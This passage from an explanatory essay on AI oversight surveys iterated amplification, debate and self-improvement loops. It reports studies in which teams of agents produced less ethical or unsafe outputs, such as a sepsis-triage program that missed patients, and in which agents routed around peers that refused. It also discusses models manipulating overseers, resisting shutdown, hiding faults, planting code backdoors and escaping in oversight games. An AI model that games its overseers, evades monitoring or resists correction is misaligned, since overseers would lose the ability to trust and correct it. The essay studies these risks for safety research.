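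A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a sound argument. It could assign each of ten true subclaims a 90% probability and insist that one of them must be false. Each estimate is only slightly wrong, but together they reject a true conclusion. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a condition called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

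When a conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion has a 10% chance of failing. Conclusions that draw on a lot of overlapping evidence are much more stable. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Around 100 of those 400 would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, which makes ρ about 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being flawed, the majority has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong. A conclusion that needed all 600 studies to be right could be wrong every time, even if each study were slightly less likely to be flawed.

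The weight in the reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that exposing the estimator late in the debate makes up for earlier losses. With d levels of splitting, an honest prover that knows the answers and has a stable split can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps its average payoff down to about

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹

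A prover therefore does best by answering correctly. With three levels, an honest prover's payoff is 1/16 if ρ is 2, but 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, and a payoff that small would be very hard to detect in training.

If the prover has no stable split, the method rejects its argument even when the argument is correct. This is safer than accepting a false argument, but it means that in blocking obfuscated arguments, the method also rejects sound ones that resemble them. Mathematical proofs usually have no stable split because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts and leave the less precise claims to debate.

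The guarantee also has practical limits. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction uses the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. Three researchers who later joined as authors found an error in the original proof and corrected it with a new definition of stability, which the July 2026 version uses.

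### Tests so far

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters, to play both prover and estimator on reading comprehension questions. A stronger language model judged the final claims in place of a person. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In one transcript from a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%.

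Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. That may be right, but models that can't write a sensible subclaim aren't a fair test of it. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though both are small by current standards. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't test whether a prover could hide a mistake.

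Simpler kinds of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, describes training models on mathematics problems with rewards from a language model judge. When a single model was trained for the judge's approval, its accuracy rose briefly and then fell while its reward kept rising. Accuracy held up better when two models debated. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat advice from a single model on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. These results support debate as a training method, but they don't show that it works for a long argument in which neither side can find the mistake.

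### What makes a task splittable

The parts of a task should be independent, so that changing the answer to one doesn't change the right answer to another. A city can estimate the construction costs of two distant stations separately, but not their passenger numbers if a new line connects them. A developer can test for independence by changing one answer and counting how many others need revising.

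Each part should also have a result that is short enough to pass on easily. In the permutation task, the rest of the work needed only a locker number, however long the trail was. But the engineers designing a device had to know why their colleagues had made each choice, because the reasons determined which changes were still possible.

For a task to be split, someone has to be able to check each piece without seeing the rest, and one undetected mistake shouldn't be enough to make the conclusion fail. If one mistake would be enough, the developer can look for extra evidence that supports the conclusion in a different way. For example, a cost estimate for a transit design is more reliable when it is based on ten comparable projects with similar costs than on one calculation with ten steps.

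Finally, the answer shouldn't depend on a pattern spread thinly across the whole task. Suppose the odds that a model is deceiving its developers start at 1 to 10,000, and each of 1,000 conversations provides independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.01. Together they multiply the odds by about 21,000, making deception about twice as likely as not. Someone who read only one conversation would reasonably report nothing unusual, and combining a thousand such reports would not reveal the pattern. If each reader reported the figure of 1.01 instead, one person could multiply the figures and find the pattern, but the readers would have to know what to measure before they started.

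## Does good behaviour carry over from the parts to the whole, and from one round to the next?

IDA aims to produce models that people can trust even when nobody can check their work. The argument for this is an induction, the kind of proof that shows a whole row of dominoes will fall because the first one falls and each one knocks over the next. It has three premises:

1. The person, H, is trustworthy, and the first model, X₀, is too weak to do harm.
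2. If a model is trustworthy, so is a team made of H and copies of that model. In other words, amplification preserves trustworthiness.
3. If the team is trustworthy, so is a model trained to imitate it. In other words, distillation preserves trustworthiness too.

If all three hold, every later model is trustworthy, however capable it is. The argument is attractive because nobody has to judge the later models' work directly. But a failure in one round can affect every round after it.

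### What has to be preserved

Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, objected that a system is aligned, in the sense of acting in people's interests, only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter is harmless while it can only sort messages, but might not be if it could also influence who sends them. Each round of IDA gives the new model harder tasks and more options, so the last model's good behaviour on its own tasks is weak evidence that the next one will behave well.

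In a later discussion, a reader gave the example of an AI system that takes no account of how much electricity it uses. It starts at one watt and uses ten times as much after each round of improvement. Its disregard for electricity use stays the same throughout, but nobody would notice a problem in the early rounds. After ten rounds, the system would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors.

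Christiano's answer was to require that a trustworthy model both avoid harmful actions and judge its successors in a way that keeps them trustworthy in the same sense. The induction is then logically valid, but its premises are harder to establish, because H has to make sure that X₀, which can do very little, will pass on a property that matters mainly in much more capable models.

Christiano also hopes to preserve corrigibility, a tendency to help the user and keep the user in control, which is simpler than a full set of human values. Wei Dai explained the appeal in the discussion below Armstrong's post. A model with slightly wrong values may have a reason to manipulate H or resist being switched off, whereas a model that has learned corrigibility slightly wrong would probably still let people correct it. Dai warned that this advantage might not be real, and that it depends on H. A religious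 fanatic who used the system to impose their own values would not teach it to keep users in control.

### Do trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole?

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the second premise with a comparison to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. Even if the system as a whole understands Chinese, the person doesn't, so they can't use it to order the food they like. Yudkowsky argued that good people who each carry out a tiny part of a huge computation are equally powerless, because their goodness applies only to what they understand.

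Yudkowsky's example was a team of workers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and work for only one day. Their task is to invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced way of training neural networks that is hard to explain without calculus. If they succeed without any of them understanding it, the intelligence must lie in the procedure they followed, and none of them could tell whether the result was being used for good or ill. Yudkowsky was more comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, who would have time to understand what they were doing.

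Christiano replied that the argument had never been that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. In Christiano's view, systems become harmful because something in them is searching hard for the wrong thing. The plan is to start with weak models that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies could still carry out a harmful search together, and that the method would then have failed. Christiano saw the disagreement as mostly about whether hard thinking can be split into steps that the workers understand, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

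The reply makes the second premise more plausible by narrowing it, but a harmful search can consist entirely of harmless steps. A team might ask ten copies for ways to present a transit plan to the city council, ask ten more which version people would find most convincing, and keep the version they pick. The team is then searching for persuasive messages regardless of whether they are true, even though no one has done anything wrong.

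Armstrong described how this could happen within IDA. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce answers that H accepts quickly. After a few more rounds, the models could be extremely good at getting H's approval, and H would have only those models to help detect this. Checking for corrupted models has the same weakness, because it favours models that look honest, and a corrupt model may be better at that than an honest one. Armstrong thought these problems were easy to fix, but doubted that anyone could find all the others.

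Wentworth raised a related worry about HCH, which involves no training. A worker near the bottom of the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a gripping argument. The workers above can pass on only part of what they read, and they are more likely to pass on a message like this, whether or not it is correct. Answers that leave out the evidence against them are also more likely to be passed on.

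Suppose a million workers at the bottom of a tree each send up one message, and each worker above them reads ten messages and passes on one. After six levels, one message is left. If one in 100,000 of the original messages is gripping but false, the tree starts with about ten of them. The chance that one of these reaches the top is 1 in 100,000 if workers choose at random, but one will almost certainly get there if they always choose the most gripping message. A larger tree makes this worse because it contains more false messages.

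This example exaggerates the danger for IDA as Christiano and colleagues designed it. H asks a few questions, gets one answer to each and combines them, so H doesn't have to choose one answer over the others. That choice does arise if a developer generates many answers and keeps the best, a common way to improve a model's results. Experiments would help because they can rule out a false claim however convincing it is. Wentworth said that a way to run them would make the whole scheme look a lot more promising. Christiano's low-bandwidth overseers, who see only very short messages, are another defence.

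### Teams of agents that behave worse than one agent

Researchers can now test the second premise on teams of language models, each trained by its developer to behave well. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on ten consulting jobs and two software projects, all of which involved a conflict between profit and ethics. They based the consulting jobs on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One job was to find ways to make a regional bank more profitable, and it drew on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had increased its profits through discriminatory lending.

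With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met business goals better than single agents did, but their consulting proposals scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from single agents that refused the job and so got perfect ethics scores, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters also found a gap when they judged a sample of proposals without knowing where they came from.

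In the transcripts, agents working on a narrow part of the job lost sight of ethical limits on the whole job. The transcripts also showed a simple form of the selection Wentworth had described. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on with the willing ones. The final proposal was therefore mostly the work of agents that had not objected.

The follow-up *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies on five Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them,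 the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

A single agent did the whole job, while in a team a project manager divided it among eight coders. With three of the models, teams wrote programs that caught far fewer cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. For two less capable models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from the model's capability or from its results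 on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Coders responsible for one module often never ran the whole program on real data. Those who noticed that it missed patients were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

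Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and reviews that focused on safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. It also worked on the news task, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

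These results support part of Yudkowsky's objection. Individually well-behaved agents made a worse system because none of them was responsible for the whole, and the best remedy was to appoint a safety lead. H has that job in IDA but sees only the answers to the subquestions, while the safety lead could open any file. When a task is too large for one mind, nobody can see all the work. A developer could still apply part of the remedy by having H ask in every round what harm the combined answer might do, and by sending the safety specification with each subquestion.

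The agents in these teams had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared them with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models from three developers. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as percentages of the best possible outcome.

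| What the agents shared | Team | Coordinator | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% | 64% | A team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | Giving everyone the order of priority and dropping the last request (97%) |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on facts from any caller (95.3%) |
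| A group order or booking | About half the coordinator's rate | – | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

No single remedy worked everywhere. Putting one agent in charge helped greatly with the computing budget. With group orders, letting only a lead agent check out was hardly better than trying again, because agents often completed the order before reading their messages. A user's special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but the agent saw it in time in only 47% to 67%.

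Some of these failures, such as agents from other developers cancelling each other's jobs, shouldn't arise in IDA because the copies all work for the same person. Other failures have little to do with conflicting interests. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents sometimes failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls. In 80% of those cases, some agent knew all the relevant facts by the end. A tree of copies could also fail to act on an important fact that one of the copies knows.

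### Does imitation copy aims as well as outputs?

The third premise concerns distillation. Armstrong had no real objection to this step and thought experiments would show whether it works. Yudkowsky was much more worried about it, although he found imitation the most interesting part of Christiano's plan.

Imitation is appealing because a perfect imitation of a good person has that person's properties and no others. Training a system to produce a result doesn't give this assurance. A developer who wants a program that solves Rubik's cubes can easily test whether it does, but the test won't show whether the program also sends out hidden radio signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would write a program that only solves the cube.

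Exact imitation is extremely hard, though. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is easier to beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than to play so much like him that an expert can't tell the difference. A system that could imitate a person perfectly would need all of that person's abilities and more, so developers would need a very powerful system before they could begin, and they would not yet have any reason to trust it.

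If the imitation is less exact, its safety depends on the kind of errors it makes. A slightly less clever copy of H is probably still safe, but a copy that only seems the same to human judges could have any flaw they can't detect. Training compares outputs, and different aims can produce the same outputs. An employee who cares about the customers and one who only wants a promotion may behave identically while the manager is watching. Yudkowsky compared this to evolution, which selected genes for how well they spread and produced humans, who have aims of their own.

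Rare departures from good behaviour are especially hard to find. Yudkowsky imagined a huge group of imitated workers who send each other a quadrillion messages, and in which changing a billion messages, or one in a million, would be enough to corrupt the result. Someone who checked a million random messages would have a 37% chance of missing every bad one. At one day per check, this would take one person about 4,000 working years. Christiano believed that cleverer methods would need only a few checks to expose each bad model.

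Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and was not relying on it, because the plan had two further parts. One was informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer understands enough of a model's internal workings to recognise when it has chosen an action for a harmful side effect. The other was a set of techniques for finding situations in which a model would behave very badly, or for proving that there are none. A model that passed both tests might still imitate poorly and make many mistakes, but its mistakes wouldn't serve any harmful aim.

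Christiano considered both problems hard and said that proving either one impossible to solve would be close to fatal for the approach. The third premise therefore depends on separate methods for looking inside models and testing them, since it doesn't follow from how distillation works. Every other way of training powerful models needs those methods too.

### How small are the steps?

Christiano is optimistic mainly because no overseer has to supervise a system vastly more capable than itself. Before anyone tries to build a trustworthy AI system with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Training increases a model's ability gradually, so the gap between the best trusted system and the one in training can stay small.

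Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the 2018 paper with Christiano and Amodei, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that a trustworthy system with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but that developers probably won't have one. In this answer, a learning system powerful enough to start the process might already develop dangerous aims, and a competitor who skips the careful steps would reach an IQ of 200 first. Christiano replied that the process starts with models weaker than people, like those that already existed, and that AlphaGo Zero had also learned through a series of slightly better players.

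Small steps also mean more rounds, and each round is another chance for something to go wrong. If each round has a 99% chance of preserving good behaviour and the rounds are independent, the chance that it survives ten rounds is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

If each round carries an independent 1% risk of losing good behaviour, the chance that it survives 69 rounds is about 50%. Halving the size of the steps would turn ten rounds into twenty, which improves the overall odds only if the risk in each round falls by more than half, from 1% to below 0.5%.

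Real rounds would not be independent. If the 1% is the chance that the whole method rests on a mistake, ten rounds could be almost as safe as one. If later models are harder to oversee, the risk grows from round to round. Corrigibility could reduce the risk by letting people repair small faults before they build up, while a model that hid its faults would increase it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by researchers at MIT, puts numbers on how success depends on the gap. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system that is trying to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess. If the system's rating in the game is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

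p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The overseer's chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind. The researchers measured general ability separately from skill at a particular game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. In their model, a player needs a minimum of general ability to play at all. Above that minimum, its skill at the game rises steadily with general ability until there is nothing left to learn, as happens in noughts and crosses.

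They measured how well models played four games in each role, then calculated the chance of success for chains of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The last column of the table assumes the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and the chain has the best possible number of rounds.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Success of the whole chain |
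|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | Both, but overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | The judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both, but attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | The overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge flipping a coin would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

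A simplified case shows why adding rounds doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The final system is again 400 points ahead.

| Rounds | Gap in general ability per round | Chance that each round succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
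| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% |

Two rounds are better than one, but ten are much worse. The overseer loses about one game in eleven even with almost no gap, and those risks add up. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, the chance of success would be highest with a single round, at 9%, and a second round would lower it to 6%. Keeping the gap small helps only when the overseer has the easier job. In IDA, amplification is supposed to provide that advantage by giving the overseer a team.

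The percentages are not estimates of how often IDA would fail. No person took part in the games, and only Mafia had a team of overseers, five villagers who discussed their suspicions and voted. The more capable systems were hostile because they were prompted to be, whereas IDA is meant to avoid creating a hostile system. The researchers measured single rounds and only calculated the results for chains. Some games were also odd tests of ability. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because their programs worked more often, but their working backdoors were no better hidden. In Wargames, another language model decided what happened, so the game tested storytelling more than the ability to escape.

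### Do traits drift when models train on each other's work?

In IDA, each model learns from answers that an earlier model helped to produce. A slight tendency to flatter people could therefore grow from round to round until it dominated. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving small open models a trait and then training each new generation on the last one's output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) The seven traits included sycophancy, hostility to humanity, superstitious optimism about luck and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Another language model scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first generation's.

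Two of their three methods used plain imitation. Each generation started again from the original model and trained on either its predecessor's answers to users or documents its predecessor had written. Traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In the experiments with documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait, and these exceptions were fragile. In one case, the belief in luck grew stronger when 24 examples had created it but faded when there were 26. None of ten repeats of that run with different random numbers showed the increase. Models whose traits did grow tended to become incoherent, and one replied almost entirely in lucky emojis.

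The third method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer one answer to another. In each round, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Traits reliably grew stronger when each round continued from the previous round's weights, and the models often remained fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model.

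This is good news about harmful traits, but IDA also needs good traits to survive, and the same experiments show that traits can fade. Larger training sets helped, and with enough data a trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. The results also suggest that developers should be more careful with a version of IDA that trains on preferences than with one that imitates answers, especially if it keeps updating the same model. That matters because Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use rewards instead of imitation. However, the experiments used models from only two families and 12 test questions for each trait, and they didn't include amplification between rounds.

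Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models from four companies write their own system prompts, the text that tells a model how to behave. Each model started with an empty prompt and could rewrite it, try it out in conversations and decide when to stop. In separate runs, each model was asked to make itself better, make itself happier or do whatever it liked. Each model did each task three times, for 54 runs in all.

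The two Claude models always decided they had finished, usually within a few versions, but GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101. About 30% of the distinct words in each new version had not been in the previous one, but many of the changes just replaced one adjective with another, such as "Innovative" with "Pioneering". Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' prompts, even after 100 changes.

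That stability is weaker evidence for IDA than it may seem. The study measured the values expressed in the prompts, but a model can be dishonest even when its prompt endorses honesty. The models' weights also never changed, whereas each round of IDA replaces them. Every new version in the study therefore came from a model with the same training, which could supply the same values each time.

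## Why do the same techniques raise concerns about capability?

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a training signal on tasks that people can't judge. The first was that machine learning systems could then perform new tasks. The second was safety, because developers with a better signal could stop relying on crude proxies such as user satisfaction. The two are hard to separate because training makes a model better at whatever the signal rewards. A method that supplies a good signal for designing transit systems also produces a model that can design them, and the same method applied to AI research produces a model that can help build its successor.

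Iterated amplification involves a person because nothing else defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that with an outside measure of quality, nobody would have to propose how to split the task, and an AI system could search for whatever worked best. So wherever an automatic check can replace human judgement, the loop of producing better answers and training on them can run without a person. It also runs faster, because no time is spent waiting for a reviewer.

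Splitting tasks also makes misuse easier, because people can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless.

### The same loop without a person

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a loop of this kind for language models, inspired by expert iteration. It works as follows:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each of thousands of questions.
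2. A program keeps the attempts whose final answer matches an answer key.
3. Where the model failed, the program reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
4. The original model trains on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, with the hints removed.
5. The newly trained model answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats until the results stop improving.

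They tried it on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the trained model scored 72.5%. That was 35.9 percentage points more than GPT-J scored with worked examples alone, and about the same as a model 30 times its size scored after training directly on the answers. On addition problems, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without reasoning.

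Nobody checked the reasoning that led to each answer. Each common-sense question has five options, so a guess is right one time in five. If a model reasons soundly on 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, 68% of its answers will match the answer key. About one in eight of those will come with reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer, and the next model will train on that reasoning too.

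DeepSeek ran a much larger loop with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a first version, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. A program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran computer code against tests. Training then scored each attempt against the others at the same question:

A = (r − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose a right answer earns a reward r of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

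R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the model took a vote among several of its answers. Over 10,400 training steps, the program scored about 5.3 million attempts, which would have taken a person marking one a minute more than 40 working years.

The loops compare with iterated amplification as follows:

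| | Iterated amplification | STaR | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of better answers | A person coordinates copies of the model | Written reasoning, with the answer as a hint after a failure | 16 attempts at each question |
| What decides which answers are good | How the person splits the question and combines the results | An answer key | Known answers and software tests |
| What the model learns from | The team's answers | Its own successful reasoning | The score of each attempt relative to the rest |
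| When people contribute judgement | Throughout training | Beforehand, in the questions, answers and examples | Beforehand, in the questions, answers and tests |

### What is lost when the person drops out?

All three methods use extra computation to get better answers than the model usually gives, then train the model to produce such answers directly. Without the person, the loop loses its source of value judgements. An answer key can record that 7 × 8 is 56, but not how much construction noise a faster train is worth. To use the automatic loop on transit systems, a developer first has to turn that question into a formula, which brings back the problem of proxies.

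The loop also removes any pressure on the model to reason in a way that people can follow. DeepSeek left out human demonstrations on the theory that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples in a more natural style and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, a tradeoff that other developers might not accept.

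Distillation then makes it possible to copy the gains with little compute. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* recounts that one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47%. DeepSeek published the distilled models, so anyone could use abilities that had taken a far larger training run to produce.

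Researchers who want to remove people from the process and researchers who work on oversight both start from the limits of human supervision. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that expert labels are scarce and expensive, and that human feedback may stop being informative as models reach human ability. Oversight researchers respond by helping the human supervisor, whereas Yang, Xerri and colleagues describe a system that people only start. The model then gathers data, selects the best of it, trains on it and evaluates the results. People may still supply tools such as a separate judge, but the loop needs no continuing human supervision.

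### How far can such a loop go?

A loop that trains on verified solutions feeds itself, because a better model solves more problems and so produces more training data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, worked out when this leads to steady progress. If a model currently gets a share x of the questions right, then leaving out a small correction, their theory guarantees that after the next round it will probably get at least

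F(x) ≈ 1 − γ − k/√x

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average. The number k measures how much having too little data worsens the model's performance. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions in each round, so using nine times as many questions divides k by three.

Take γ as 5% and a model that starts at 20%. Applying the formula repeatedly gives these guaranteed scores:

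| Round | k = 0.3 | k = 0.1 (nine times as many questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 73% |
| 2 | 38% | 83% |
| 3 | 46% | 84% |
| 6 | 54% | 84% |

Both columns level off, at about 54% and 84%, however many rounds follow. With the smaller set of questions, a model that starts below about 14% has no guarantee of improving, because it solves too few problems to learn from. These are lower limits, so a real model may do better, but they fit the common experience that such loops improve quickly and then stall. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a different kind of training, such as reinforcement learning, to get past the plateau.

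They also proved that moving from easy questions to hard ones can give a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture, provided the difficulty levels differ by a moderate amount. The order hardly matters if the levels are too similar, and the model still can't solve the next level if the gap is too large. Experiments on school mathematics and a puzzle about graphs supported the theory.

The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification also went from small problems to large ones, but the model could learn from problems it could not yet solve alone. R1-Zero learns from a problem only if the model sometimes solves it. STaR can also learn from problems the model fails, but only by showing it the answer, which someone must already know. Iterated amplification requires neither occasional success nor a known answer, as long as a team of copies of the model can solve the problem in pieces. Task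 decomposition can therefore supply the first successes that an automatic loop needs, which makes it useful to someone who cares only about capability.

Some loops get worse instead of levelling off. In self-distillation, one model plays both teacher and student. The teacher receives a hint, such as a summary of an earlier attempt, and the student learns to act like the teacher without seeing the hint. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this for three cycles with small open models on text-based household tasks and a crafting game. With one existing method, the eight-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 57% to 66.7% after the first cycle, then fell to 41.4% by the third.

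Jin and colleagues found that the models' performance with the hints also declined. Each student becomes the next teacher, so a student that gets worse at using hints also becomes a worse teacher. Their remedy, ReSAIL, trains on the steps where the hint changes the teacher's behaviour most, gives each attempt equal weight, and keeps the student's behaviour with hints close to the old teacher's. The table gives success rates on unfamiliar household tasks for the four-billion-parameter model, which started at 39.6%.

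| What the researchers added | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| Choosing the most informative steps | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Equal weight for each attempt | 51.3% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Preserving the use of hints | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| All three | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Choosing the best steps gave the largest gain at first, but that gain had disappeared by the third cycle. Of the individual changes, only preserving the use of hints led to steady improvement. ReSAIL raised success in the final cycle by an average of 22.5 percentage points across all settings. Three cycles on two simple benchmarks can't show where the improvement would end, but they suggest that a collapse may reflect a fixable fault in the training method. It would therefore be unwise to rely on such loops failing by themselves.

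The same fault could affect iterated amplification. If learning to answer directly made the model worse at answering subquestions or using other copies' results, the next team would be weaker, even though the person would coordinate it as well as before.

### The loop in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In the scenario, two breakthroughs produce the company's third major system, Agent-3, in March 2027. One is iterated distillation and amplification. The other lets the model reason in long strings of numbers instead of words, so researchers have to ask it to translate its thoughts.

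No person takes part in the scenario's version of IDA. To amplify the model, OpenBrain lets it think for longer, use tools, consult other copies and keep only the best results. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to reach the same results quickly. According to the scenario, early versions had worked for years on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. The breakthrough comes when models can judge subjective qualities, such as how good a piece of work is, well enough for the loop to spread to many other tasks.

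OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Yet its progress on algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because coding is one part of research and other parts become bottlenecks. People still manage the copies, partly because good judgement about which experiments to run has proved hard to train. People need several days to verify one day of Agent-3's work, so checking falls behind, and the company uses the older Agent-2 to help with it.

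Most of the authors expected slower progress than this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, one author still considered 2027 the most likely year for such rapid progress, but by publication all their median forecasts were later. The co-author suggests reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". An update in July 2025 pushed back the median forecast for a superhuman coder by 1.5 years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), another co-author explains that a concrete scenario gives others something to disagree with and build on.

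By late 2026, some of this resembled actual AI development. AI models write most of the code at the leading companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems across the industry were getting better at building the next generation of AI, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). In November, he wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without human help, but might be able to soon.

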